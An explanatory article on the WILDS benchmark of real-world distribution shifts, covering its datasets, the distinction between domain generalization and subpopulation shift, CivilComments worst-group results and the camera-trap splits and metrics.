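# The WILDS benchmark: testing models on distribution shifts from real deployments

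## What WILDS is and what it contains

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets for testing whether a machine-learning model still works in places, times or groups of people that differ from those it was trained on. A Stanford-led group released it in December 2020. The datasets come from fields where people already use such models or would like to, including wildlife monitoring, cancer pathology, drug discovery and poverty mapping. Each one reproduces a change that a model would encounter in real use, such as a new camera or hospital.

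The hospital dataset shows the problem most plainly. Pathologists examine lymph-node tissue under a microscope to see whether a breast cancer has spread. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to do a small part of this work by predicting whether the middle of a square patch of a slide contains tumour. The training slides came from three Dutch hospitals. The classifier was right on 93.2% of other patches from the same slides, but on only 70.3% of patches from a different hospital. Half the patches contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%. Earlier work on similar slides suggests that the main cause is differences in how hospitals stain tissue, which change its colour.

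### Shifts, domains and averages

The standard way to test a model is to shuffle all the data, train on one part and score the model on the rest. Shuffling makes the two parts similar, but data in deployment often differs from the training data, as the Stanford AI Lab points out in its account of WILDS. A good score on shuffled data is then weak evidence that the model will work well in, for example, a new hospital. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is tested or used on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed robustness to distributional change among its problems, with the example of a speech recogniser that is trained on clean recordings, fails on noisy ones and stays highly confident in its errors.

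Koh and colleagues describe shifts in terms of domains, which are sources of data such as a hospital, camera, country or reviewer. They treat each domain as having its own fixed distribution, meaning a stable pattern of inputs and correct answers, and a dataset as a mixture of domains. Each example consists of an input, the answer to predict and a label for its domain. A domain shift is any change in the mixture between training and test. The test domains may be absent from training (domain generalization), or they may all appear in training but in different proportions (subpopulation shift). Some of the datasets combine the two in a hybrid setting.

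The framework treats each domain's data distribution as fixed. If a hospital replaces its scanner and its distribution changes, the framework can only represent this by counting the hospital as two domains, before and after the change. WILDS does something similar for satellite images, where the year is part of the domain.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), is the baseline throughout WILDS, and it ignores domains. It computes the model's loss (a number for how wrong a prediction is) on each training example, averages the losses, and adjusts the model to lower the average. The procedure doesn't distinguish a pattern that holds at every hospital from one that holds only at the three in the training set, and a group that supplies few examples has little effect on the average.

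Each result includes in-distribution (ID) performance, measured without the shift, and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance, measured under it. The tumour classifier scores 93.2% ID and 70.3% OOD. ID performance is measured differently across datasets, so a gap between ID and OOD is hard to interpret without knowing which comparison was used. For the tumour classifier, ID performance is measured on other patches from the training slides. For online comments, it is the average over all comments, which is compared with performance on the group on which the model does worst. For wheat fields, it is the performance of a second model whose training data included some images from the test regions.

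### Why the earlier tests were not enough

Researchers had tested models on shifted data for years before WILDS, mostly using shifts they created themselves. David, Kundaje and colleagues sort these tests into two groups in *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, the slides for their conference talk. In the first group, researchers alter the data. ImageNet-C corrupts ordinary photographs with noise and similar damage, Colored MNIST changes the colours of handwritten digits, and Waterbirds puts birds on new backgrounds. In the second group, researchers leave the images unchanged but deliberately split them into training and test sets that differ. PACS, for instance, tests whether a model trained only on cartoons and other stylised pictures can recognise objects in photographs.

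The argument against relying on these tests is that robustness to one shift does not guarantee robustness to another. Koh and colleagues cite 2020 work by Taori and colleagues and by Djolonga and colleagues, in which models that withstood image corruptions still failed when the test images came from a different dataset. They also cite Xie and colleagues, who found that a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset consistently harmed it on real satellite imagery. (Two of those researchers, Sang Michael Xie and Percy Liang, also worked on WILDS.) The satellite result is more worrying, because a developer who trusted the standard test would have made the deployed model worse.

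This evidence shows only that the carry-over can fail. Koh and colleagues mention a case where it worked, in which training with added blur improved performance on photographs that were already blurry. They also acknowledge that artificial shifts are better for finding causes. If only the background of a picture changes and accuracy drops, the background caused the drop. In a real shift, the cause is harder to isolate because many things change together, such as the light, angle, vegetation and mix of animals from one camera trap to the next. For some of the WILDS datasets, Koh and colleagues could not say exactly what caused the drop.

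### What a dataset needed to get in

The team built WILDS largely from datasets that specialists had already collected, and changed most of them, often substantially. To be included, a dataset had to meet three conditions.

To be included in WILDS, a dataset's distribution shift had to cause a large drop in performance. The team trained standard models with empirical risk minimization (ERM) and kept only datasets on which the out-of-distribution score fell well below the in-distribution score. They rejected several realistic shifts, including some in policing and product reviews, because the shift barely lowered performance or did not explain the poor scores. This selection makes sense for a benchmark meant to give researchers a problem to fix, but it also means that the average drop across WILDS is not an estimate of how much a typical real-world shift lowers performance.

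It also had to matter to someone in the field, so the team consulted people who work in each application. Koh and colleagues judge realism separately for the data, for the task with its metric, and for the split between training and test, because a dataset can be realistic in one respect and not in another. Datasets often combine real photographs with an unrealistic split. For example, a pedestrian detector trained only on daytime pictures will struggle at night, but any sensible developer would have included night pictures from the start. The task can also fall short of realism. Conservationists would like to know how many animals of each species live in an area. The WILDS task asks for the species in each photograph, which is a useful step toward that count.

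The last condition was potential leverage, meaning that a model must have some chance of succeeding, since no training method can prepare for an arbitrary change. Every WILDS training set therefore contains several domains and labels each example with its domain, so that a method might learn what stays the same across them. The amount of leverage varies widely. The tumour dataset has three training hospitals, the wildlife dataset has 243 training cameras, and the molecule dataset has 44,930 training clusters of related compounds.

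### The ten datasets

| Dataset | Input | Prediction | Domain | Kind of shift | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Camera-trap photo | Animal species | Camera | Domain generalization | Macro F1 |
| Camelyon17 | Patch of a tissue slide | Tumour or not | Hospital | Domain generalization | Average accuracy |
| RxRx1 | Microscope image of cells | Genetic treatment | Experimental batch | Domain generalization | Average accuracy |
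| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecule, as a graph | Results of 128 lab assays | Scaffold (structural cluster) | Domain generalization | Average precision, averaged over assays |
| GlobalWheat | Overhead photo of a wheat field | Boxes around wheat heads | Place, time and sensor | Domain generalization | Detection accuracy, averaged over domains |
| CivilComments | Online comment | Toxic or not | Demographic groups mentioned | Subpopulation shift | Worst-group accuracy |
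| FMoW | Satellite image | Building or land use | Year and region | Hybrid | Accuracy in the worst region |
| PovertyMap | Satellite image | Asset wealth | Country, urban or rural | Hybrid | Correlation with survey data, the lower of urban and rural |
| Amazon | Product review | Star rating | Reviewer | Hybrid | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
| Py150 | Python code | Next token | Code repository | Hybrid | Accuracy on class and method names |

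Each dataset's metric is chosen to suit its application. Macro F1 computes the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for each species and averages the results with equal weight, so a rare antelope counts as much as the empty frames that make up a third of the photographs. Four of the datasets (CivilComments, FMoW, PovertyMap and Amazon) report performance in the worst case or near the low end of the results, because the average can be high even when a model performs poorly for one region or group.

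The datasets range in size from 6,515 labelled wheat images to 539,502 labelled reviews. Two of the published counts differ between papers. Koh and colleagues give 523,846 images for FMoW and 2,586 reviewers for Amazon, while *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) gives 141,696 labelled images and 3,920 reviewers. The labelled data did not change between the two papers, and the later counts are the ones to use.

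RxRx1 comes from the biotechnology company Recursion, which ran the same experiment 51 times in its automated laboratory. Most of the wells in each run hold human cells and a short strand of RNA that suppresses a particular gene, and the model has to identify from a microscope image which of 1,139 treatments the cells received. Small differences in temperature, humidity or reagents affect every image in a run. Biologists call these batch effects, and the model is tested on runs that are absent from training. In the 2021 baselines, an ERM model classified 29.9% of the test images correctly, compared with 39.8% when the team replaced some training images with images from the test runs. Higher accuracy is possible, and the best entrants in a 2019 contest on the fuller original data came close to perfect. They had heavier models and some labels from the test runs. They also exploited the fixed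 layout of the experiment, which Koh and colleagues ask WILDS users not to do because it has nothing to do with generalizing.

WILDS took its molecule dataset, OGB-MolPCBA, unchanged from the Open Graph Benchmark, an earlier collection of graph data. Drug researchers want predictions for compounds unlike those they have already measured, so the largest scaffolds (core structures) go into training and each of the 43,793 test molecules has a scaffold to itself. Only 1.4% of the labels are positive, so a model could be very accurate by always predicting "inactive". The benchmark instead scores how well a model ranks active molecules above inactive ones. The 2021 baseline scored 27.2 on this split and 34.4 on a random split.

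For GlobalWheat, research institutes in 12 countries photographed wheat fields from above, and the model draws a box around each head of grain. Training images come from Europe, validation images from Asia and Africa, and test images from North America and Australia. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with a true box (their shared area divided by their combined area) is at least half. The score for an image is the number of correct boxes divided by the total of correct, missed and false ones. The baseline averaged 49.6%, against 63.3% for a model that had trained on some images from the test sites. The baseline scored 77.1% on the photographs from Saskatoon in Canada, but 17.9% on one set from Maricopa, Arizona. The Arizona photographs are hard even without a distribution shift, with strong contrast and heads hidden under leaves, and the model trained on test-site images scored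 only 48.9% on them.

### The parts of a split

Py150, the code-completion dataset, has all the parts that a WILDS split can have. It contains 150,000 Python files from the code-hosting site GitHub, and the team divided them as follows:

- Training: 79,866 files from 5,477 repositories.
- ID validation: 5,000 other files from the training repositories.
- ID test: 20,000 more files from the training repositories.
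- OOD validation: 5,160 files from 261 new repositories.
- OOD test: 39,974 files from another 2,471 repositories.

The out-of-distribution (OOD) test set produces the official score. Developers use the OOD validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Its domains differ from both the training and test domains, so developers can tune for unfamiliar domains without using the test set. The in-distribution (ID) sets are for comparison. On class and method names, the ERM baseline scored 75.4% on the ID test set and 67.9% on the OOD test set. Counting every token narrows the gap to 74.5% against 69.6%, because brackets and keywords are the same in everyone's code. The official score uses class and method names because, according to the WILDS announcement of the dataset, programmers most often ask completion tools for them.

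The baseline model for Py150 had already been trained on CodeSearchNet, a public code collection that overlaps with Py150. WILDS therefore put every overlapping repository into the training set and kept them all out of the validation and test sets. Otherwise, some of the repositories meant to be new to the model would have been in its earlier training data.

According to the documentation of the WILDS software package, four datasets lack an ID validation set, an ID test set, or both. Camelyon17 has no ID test set because, in practice, nobody would label a random scatter of patches on a slide and leave the patches between them unlabeled. RxRx1 has no ID validation set, and OGB-MolPCBA and CivilComments have neither set. The package calls the official sets "val" and "test" and marks the ID sets with the prefix "id". For most of the datasets, the official sets are the shifted ones, though a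 newcomer can easily take "val" and "test" to be the ID sets.

### Releases

WILDS launched with seven datasets on 14 December 2020, the same month as its preprint (Sagawa, 2020, *WILDS v1.0 Release*). Version 1.1 added Py150 and changed some of the existing datasets and default models, so the team asked everyone with experiments under way to update. Scores from version 1.0 may therefore not match later ones. Version 1.2 added GlobalWheat and RxRx1 on 19 July 2021, bringing the total to ten (Sagawa, 2021, *WILDS v1.2 Release + ICML Announcement*). The paper appeared that same week at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021).

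WILDS 2.0 was released on 12 December 2021. According to *WILDS v2.0 Release* (Koh, 2021), it added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the ten datasets. The labeled data, splits and metrics did not change, so scores from version 1.2 remain comparable with later ones. Version 2.0 was still current in 2026.

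## Telling unseen domains from shifted subpopulations

A developer can measure an upper bound on a model's error before deployment if every test domain appears in the training data. For new domains, a bound also requires an assumption about how domains resemble one another. Both facts follow from the formula Koh and colleagues use to describe a shift.

### The mixture model

Number the domains by d, and write P_d for the fixed distribution of domain d. The training data mix these distributions in certain proportions, the weights q_d(train), which sum to 1. The test data mix the same distributions in other proportions:

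training distribution = Σ q_d(train) × P_d

test distribution = Σ q_d(test) × P_d

The sign Σ means a sum over all the domains. Only the weights differ between the two lines.

In domain generalization, the training and test distributions share no domains, and the usual aim is a low average error on the test distribution. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in training, but the proportions differ, and the usual aim is a low error on the test domain where the model does worst.

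The paper mistakenly defines the training domains as those with a positive *test* weight; the weight should be q_d(train). Read literally, the printed definition makes the training and test domains the same set, which rules out domain generalization.

The meanings of these terms also vary between papers. WILDS uses "domain shift" for any change in the weights, while many authors use it only when the test domains are new. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) uses it for changes in the inputs, the labels or the relation between them. "Subpopulation shift" varies less. *Mind the GAP* (2024) defines it with the same mixture formula and adds that the test weights are unknown at training time.

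### Why the worst domain sets a ceiling

Suppose a model errs on 5% of examples in a common domain and 40% in a rare one. If the common domain supplies 95% of the examples and the rare one 5%, the average error is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40% = 6.75%. If the two domains become equally common, the average rises to 22.5%, although neither the model nor either domain has changed. If only the rare domain remains, the error is 40%, the highest that any mix of these two domains can produce.

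The general rule is that the test error is a weighted average of the errors in each domain:

test error = Σ q_d(test) × (error in domain d)

A weighted average never exceeds its largest term, so the error in the worst domain bounds the error on every possible mixture. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) uses this fact to simplify training. The worst mixture always consists of a single group, so the method can check each group instead of searching over all mixtures. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) take the same shortcut in *ODP-Bench*, a benchmark for predicting how models will perform on shifted data, by using the worst subgroup as the whole test set for three datasets with subpopulation shift.

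The ceiling applies to the true error in each domain, but a developer only has an estimate. With 50 test examples from the rare domain, a measured error of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Training error is no substitute, because a large neural network can have a low loss on every group in training and still do badly on one of them in testing. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* reports that this gap is large unless training includes strong regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely. The argument for the ceiling also only works with a score that averages over examples, as accuracy does. Macro F1, the metric for the camera-trap photographs, isn't such an average.

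For an unseen domain, there is no measured error to put into the sum. A model that errs on 5% of slides at each of three training hospitals might err on 5% or 50% at a fourth, so estimating its error there requires an assumption about how the hospitals are related. One possible assumption is that the training and test domains are random draws from the same population, which is roughly true of a large network of cameras. The average score on held-out cameras then estimates the average on new ones, though the model may still do far worse on any single new camera. Another is that some relation between input and answer holds in every domain and the model relies only on that relation. Koh and colleagues say only that training and test domains are typically similar, which is weaker than either assumption and isn't enough to estimate the error on a new domain.

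The difference also affects what training can do. Under subpopulation shift, the developer has labelled examples from every domain that matters and can give more weight to the neglected domains. The developer can't do this for unseen domains, because the training data contains no examples from them.

### Choosing a setting

The same data can present either problem, depending on how people will use the model. A hospital chain that has labelled slides from all its hospitals faces subpopulation shift when patients move between them. A company that trains a classifier on those slides and sells it to other hospitals faces a domain generalization problem. Koh and colleagues give some considerations for choosing between the two settings.

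The type of domain often determines which setting fits. When domains are periods of time, domain generalization is the natural setting, since nobody can train on next year's data. Demographic groups usually call for subpopulation shift, because the training data typically has too few examples from a group but rarely has none. Patient data from another hospital or a household survey in another country is expensive, so developers often have to deploy models in places that supplied no training data. In some applications, new domains also keep appearing. New reviewers sign up with a shop every day and ecologists keep installing cameras, so a training set that covers every domain today won't cover them all next month.

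A developer should also ask whether the domain will be known when the model makes a prediction. The continent of a satellite image is known, so a model could apply a different rule to each continent. A user's demographic identity often isn't known, and Koh and colleagues usually assume under subpopulation shift that the domain label is unavailable at prediction time. With an unseen domain, the label alone is of little use because no training example has it.

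Some tests combine unseen domains with shifted subpopulations. The satellite dataset FMoW holds out later years but scores the model on regions that all appear in training. The review dataset holds out reviewers, measures the model's accuracy on each one, and takes a value near the bottom of that range as the score.

Other cases are borderline. Suppose a training set of a million images includes 20 from one country. The country is formally a seen domain, so the ceiling exists. But 20 images teach a model very little and give a poor estimate of its error, so the developer is almost as badly off as with no images. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a very rare test domain blurs their distinction, but they set no threshold.

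Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, draw the line elsewhere and count some missing groups as subpopulation shift. They describe each example by its class (the answer to predict) and its attributes (such as the background of a photograph or the sex of a patient), and divide subpopulation shift into four types:

- Spurious correlation: an attribute goes together with a class in training but not in testing.
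- Attribute imbalance: some values of an attribute are much rarer than others in training.
- Class imbalance: some classes are much rarer than others in training.
- Attribute generalization: some values of an attribute never occur in training.

Attribute generalization, which tests a model on groups unseen in training, is close to what WILDS calls domain generalization. *Change is Hard* classes it with shifts among seen groups, but the paper's experiments, with 20 algorithms, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 trained models, suggest that it belongs apart. Rebalancing the data used to train a network's classifier (the part that turns its internal features into an answer) produced relative gains over ERM of 8.1% under spurious correlation and 11.9% under class imbalance. It produced no gain under attribute imbalance and did slightly worse than ERM under attribute generalization.

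### CivilComments

CivilComments, a set of 448,000 online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, is the only WILDS dataset with subpopulation shift alone. At least ten crowdworkers reviewed each comment, and a majority vote decided its label. Crowdworkers also marked whether a comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. These marks don't indicate the author's identity.

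The team split the articles at random between training, validation and test sets, so the data don't shift between training and testing in the ordinary sense. The benchmark accounts for shift in its official score, which is the accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, the toxic and non-toxic comments for each of eight identities. By the argument about ceilings, the error rate on any future mixture of these groups can't be higher than the error rate on the worst one.

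Scoring toxic and non-toxic comments separately within each of the eight groups shows which kind of mistake a model makes on each group. Without this division, a model could be equally accurate on comments about Christians and comments about Muslims while missing abuse in one group and flagging harmless remarks in the other.

The groups overlap, so they don't fit the mixture model. A comment about Black women belongs to both the Black and female groups, and a comment that mentions no identity belongs to none. The ceiling therefore doesn't apply to every subset. Accuracy on comments that mention two identities could be lower than accuracy on either group, and Koh and colleagues had too few such comments to measure it well.

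These were the results in the 2021 baselines, each averaged over five training runs:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Equal sampling of toxic and non-toxic comments | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO on the two classes | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Equal sampling of four groups (class, and whether the comment mentions Black identity) | 89.2% | 66.2% |
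| Group DRO on the same four groups | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Group DRO concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Its best result, 70.0%, is 14.0 points above ERM, but balancing the two classes without any information about identities gives a gain of 13.2 points. The remaining 0.8-point difference is well below the standard deviation across Group DRO runs, which was 2.0 points. Koh and colleagues also tried Group DRO with 512 groups, one for each combination of class and identities, and it did about as well as the other versions.

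Most of the improvable part of the gap between 92.2% and 56.0% therefore seems to come from class imbalance rather than demographic bias, although the dataset's purpose encourages reading the gap as a measure of bias. Toxic comments are a minority of the training data, so a model that minimizes average loss predicts "toxic" too rarely and misses much of the abuse, whoever it is aimed at. For example, the ERM model scored 57.4% on toxic comments that mention other religions.

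A demographic pattern does appear once the classes are balanced. The next table gives the accuracy of Group DRO trained on the two classes, alongside the share of each identity's test comments that are toxic, calculated from the group sizes in the WILDS paper.

| Identity mentioned | Share toxic | Accuracy on non-toxic | Accuracy on toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% |
| Female | 14% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
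| Other religions | 15% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Male | 15% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Muslim | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| White | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| Black | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% |

The more often comments about a group are toxic, the more often the model wrongly flags the harmless ones. It flags about 28% of harmless comments that mention Black people and about 7% of those that mention Christians. One would expect this if the model treats the mention of an identity as evidence of toxicity. When the team trained on the four groups that single out Black identity, accuracy improved slightly on the Black groups but fell on some others, including non-toxic LGBTQ comments.

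The pattern doesn't prove that explanation, because comments about some groups may be harder to judge, with more disagreement among the crowdworkers. Training a model on one group alone and seeing whether its accuracy there rises would test this directly, but comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training data, too few for a fair trial. Koh and colleagues were able to run this kind of test on records of police stops in New York, where the model predicted whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy was worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, and training specifically on those groups didn't help. They made up more than 90% of the stops, so a shortage of data could not have been the cause. The team suspected that their data was noisier, possibly because of biased policing. Similar noise could account for part of the gap in CivilComments.

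*Change is Hard*, by Yang and colleagues, lists CivilComments under attribute imbalance and class imbalance, not spurious correlation, which supports reading it as a problem of imbalance. The paper's results also show that rebalancing can reduce performance on the worst group. On a smaller version of the dataset, with 148,304 training comments and no identity labels available, ERM reached 63.2% on the worst group. Weighting the classes in inverse proportion to their size lowered this to 59.3%, while a milder square-root weighting raised it to 68.6%. A plausible explanation is that the full weighting makes the model flag too many harmless comments, so a non-toxic group becomes the worst one.

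Worst-group accuracy is also a limited target for moderation because it counts a missed insult and a wrongly flagged comment as equally bad, while a platform may consider one worse than the other. Most of the comments date from a single year, so the dataset can't be used to test how well a model performs when the language of abuse changes.

### What a domain label leaves out

The mixture model requires each P_d to stay fixed, but a model in use can break this requirement by changing the data it receives. Koh and colleagues exclude such feedback loops from WILDS and give recommendation systems and fraud detection among their examples. Some loops change only the weights, as when users whom a speech recogniser serves badly stop using it. The ceiling on error then still holds, because it covers every set of weights. But if fraudsters study a detector and alter their methods, P_d itself changes,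 and the error measured on last year's fraud no longer bounds the error on new fraud. Treating the data before and after the change as two domains doesn't help much, because each new version of the detector may create another domain.

A more common difficulty is that a domain label shows where an example came from but not what is different there. The inputs may have changed, as when another hospital stains its slides differently. The frequencies of the answers may have changed, as in FMoW, where images from Africa show far fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes than images from other regions. Or the relation between input and answer may have changed, so that the same input now has a different correct answer. Koh and colleagues found this last kind of change in genomics, where a protein may bind to a stretch of DNA in one type of cell but not in another. They left the genomics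 dataset out of WILDS, partly because they could not train a model that worked for all the cell types even when all of them were in the training data.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to tell the cases apart, called DISDE. It compares the training data with labelled data from the target (the place of use). Two datasets can only disagree about the answer to an input if both contain inputs like it, so the method first finds the inputs they share. It trains a second classifier to guess which dataset an input came from, and gives more weight to inputs that could plausibly have come from either. It then splits the rise in the model's average loss into three differences:

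- Training data, all inputs to shared inputs. A rise here means that the target contains more of the cases that were already hard in training.
- Shared inputs, training answers to target answers. The inputs stay the same, so a rise here comes from a changed relation between input and answer.
- Target data, shared inputs to all inputs. A rise here means that the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

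The three differences add up exactly to the total rise. In one test, Cai and colleagues trained a model on census records from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, but withheld education from the inputs. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. DISDE correctly attributed a substantial part of the drop to a changed relation between input and answer. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so two people with the same record had different chances of employment in the two states. When the researchers added education to the inputs, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70% without any training data from Maryland.

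They also applied DISDE to FMoW, using the models' internal features instead of the raw images. For an ERM model, most of the drop in accuracy came from changed features. Another model, trained to make features from old and new images indistinguishable, lost less accuracy from changed features but more from a changed relation between features and answers. It was no more accurate overall. Both models were tested on the same domains, so the domain labels could not have revealed this difference.

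In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced the WhyShift benchmark and used DISDE on census and traffic data. Across 169 pairs of places or periods between which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, the main cause was usually a changed relation between input and answer (in 80% of pairs according to the introduction, 87.2% according to the results). This change accounted for 89% of the drop for a model that predicts income, trained in California and tested in Puerto Rico. A retitled version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in August 2025), found the same tendency in 172 pairs from eight datasets. Training methods designed for robustness did no better there than ordinary ones.

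How far this counts against WILDS depends on where its labels come from. Liu and colleagues expect the relation between input and label to be more stable for images and text, because a person usually produces the label by looking at the input, and would label a cow the same way whichever camera took the photo. That applies to much of WILDS, but not all. The wealth figures in PovertyMap come from household surveys, so villages in different countries may look alike from above but differ in wealth. Star ratings depend on the reviewer's habits. In one example from the WILDS paper, a reviewer calls a pair of shoes "decent", complains that the colour fades very quickly, and gives five stars. If another reviewer would give three stars with the same words, a model given only the text must get at least one of the ratings wrong, however the training data is reweighted.

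Domain labels are useful because deployers have them. A hospital knows where a slide was made when it arrives, but it can't know whether the relation between tissue and diagnosis has changed until a pathologist has labelled slides from the new site. DISDE needs those labels too. This is a good reason to build a benchmark around domains, since a test should use the information that a developer would have before deployment. It is a weaker reason to rely on domains alone after a model fails, and the WILDS team doesn't claim otherwise. In its conference talk, the team listed how to characterize and categorize the different shifts as an open question. Once a new hospital has labelled some of its slides, a developer can run DISDE on them and decide whether to collect more images of unfamiliar kinds or to look for a variable that the inputs lack.

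## Holding out whole cameras and whole hospitals

Two WILDS datasets test models on unseen domains, one on new camera traps and the other on new hospitals. The wildlife dataset has 323 cameras, which the team assigned to training, validation and testing at random, so the test score estimates how a model will do at other new cameras in the same network. The tumour dataset has five hospitals, and the team chose the test hospital because its slides looked the most distinctive. The tumour score is therefore more like a stress test on a single, unusual hospital.

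### What changes from one camera to the next

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when heat or movement triggers it. One camera can take thousands of pictures a day, which people then have to sort by species. *The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset* (Beery, Cole and Gjoka, 2020), which supplied the WILDS photographs, calls this sorting a major bottleneck. Nobody aims the camera, so an animal may be blurred, hidden behind a bush, or so close that only part of it shows. Wind in the trees also triggers cameras, and false alarms may account for up to 70% of the pictures at a location.

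Those difficulties exist at every camera, but the background, light, angle and mix of animals differ between cameras. At any one camera, the background hardly changes and the same few species keep appearing. A model can lower its training loss by learning to associate a particular clearing with a particular animal, which does not help at a new camera and may mislead the model there. Koh and colleagues think this kind of overfitting may explain the drop in their results, but they did not test this directly.

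Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) had earlier measured the problem under tighter control in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They used 57,868 photographs from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, so the region and its species stayed much the same. They trained on ten cameras, used one for validation and tested on the other nine. With empty frames removed, their classifier got 19.1% of photographs wrong at the familiar cameras and 41.0% wrong at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

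### Dividing the photographs

WILDS applies the same idea to a much larger network. The team divided 203,029 photographs as follows:

- Training: 129,809 photographs from 243 cameras.
- ID validation: 7,314 photographs from the training cameras, taken on other days.
- ID test: 8,154 photographs from the training cameras, taken on yet other days.
- OOD validation: 14,961 photographs from 32 new cameras.
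- OOD test: 42,791 photographs from another 48 cameras.

The model assigns each photograph to one of 182 classes. One class is "empty", and the others range from impala and ocelots to cows.

Each domain is strictly a location, which sometimes has several cameras, each with its own background. Splitting by location is safer because it keeps those cameras together. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) describes a cleaned version of the data with 323 training locations, and WILDS adopted its corrections.

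Each trigger produces a short burst of nearly identical frames. If one frame went into training and the next into the ID test set, the model could classify the second correctly by memorizing the first. The team therefore put all frames from a burst in the same set. This matters only for the ID sets, since each burst comes from one place and the OOD sets contain different places from the training set.

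The ID sets use days picked at random, so the model has usually seen the same camera in the same season. Beery and colleagues alternated days in their 2018 experiment because splitting the data at a single date made the test at familiar cameras harder, as vegetation and animals changed between seasons. Mixing the days isolates the effect of a new place, but it also raises the ID score. A project that trains on this year's photographs and keeps the same cameras running next year should expect to do somewhat worse than the ID score.

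The 48 test cameras are a fair sample of the network, but they don't contribute equally to the test set. The number of photographs per location ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194. The test cameras average 891 each, so a few busy ones probably supply much of the set.

Because WILDS assigns cameras at random, a test camera may stand in the same forest as a training camera. Moving to a new region is harder. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that accuracy there sometimes falls "catastrophically" because the backgrounds change and some species are new to the model. WILDS doesn't test models on new species, since the team removed test photographs of any class missing from training. Other datasets cover the move to a new region. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) tests models in a new region with a different list of species,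 and *WildIng* (2026) evaluates a model on photographs from the African savanna and from the deserts and woodlands of the American Southwest.

### Why macro F1 and accuracy disagree

The 2021 ERM baseline was a ResNet-50, a standard image network that had already trained on the general-purpose photo collection ImageNet. Koh and colleagues trained it three times and averaged the results:

| Photographs | Macro F1 | Average accuracy |
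|---|---|---|
| ID validation | 48.8 | 82.5% |
| OOD validation | 37.4 | 62.7% |
| ID test | 47.0 | 75.7% |
| OOD test | 31.0 | 71.6% |

Macro F1 falls by 16.0 points, or about a third, between the two test sets. Accuracy falls by only 4.1 points, and its standard deviation across the three runs was 2.5 points at the new cameras, so someone looking only at accuracy could doubt that the shift does much harm.

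Accuracy and macro F1 can differ widely. Suppose a test set has 900 empty frames, 90 peccaries and 10 ocelots, and a model labels everything correctly except the ocelots, which it labels as peccaries. Its accuracy is 99%. Its F1 score is 100 for empty frames, 94.7 for peccaries (a tenth of the frames it labels as peccaries are ocelots) and 0 for ocelots. Macro F1 is the average of these three scores, 64.9, so ocelots count for a third of it even though they make up only 1% of the frames.

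The test results fit this pattern. At new cameras the model still recognises most empty frames and common animals, and it seems to do worse mainly on species with few photographs. The team uses macro F1 as the official score because rare species are often the ones conservationists most need to track. Accuracy could reasonably matter more for a project that only needs to discard empty frames.

The validation cameras show the opposite pattern, with accuracy falling by 19.8 points and macro F1 by 11.4. Koh and colleagues attribute part of the difference in accuracy to chance, because the 32 validation cameras happened to have a smaller proportion of empty frames, such as those triggered by wind. Comparing the two randomly chosen sets of cameras by accuracy alone would therefore exaggerate the difference in how severe the shift is.

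Macro F1 also makes the scores harder to compare, because Koh and colleagues average over the classes present in each set, and a rare animal may appear in one set but not another. The 47.0 and the 31.0 are therefore averages over different lists of species, and a species with only a handful of photographs can change either score. Koh and colleagues expect a gap of this size to remain when the comparison uses the same cameras, but they left that comparison to future work.

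### Noisy labels, bursts and the missing detector

Some of the labels are wrong. When an animal crosses the frame during a burst, some ecologists label every image in the burst with the animal's name, including those taken after it has left, while others label each image separately. A model that correctly calls one of the mislabeled images empty is marked wrong. These errors limit the score a model can reach, so not all of the gap between 47.0 and 100 is room for improvement. Koh and colleagues point out that the errors are equally present at familiar and new cameras, which makes them a poor explanation for the drop.

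The more debatable decision was to leave MegaDetector out of the baselines. This publicly available model finds animals in camera-trap photographs and draws boxes around them. The top entrants in the 2020 iWildCam contest used it to crop each photograph to the animal before classifying it, which removes most of the background. Koh and colleagues left it out partly because its training data isn't public, so researchers can't run controlled experiments on it or check which places the data covers. Their other reason was that boxes cost more to collect than species labels, so methods that work without them would be useful. The leaderboard accepts entries that use MegaDetector but lists them as such.

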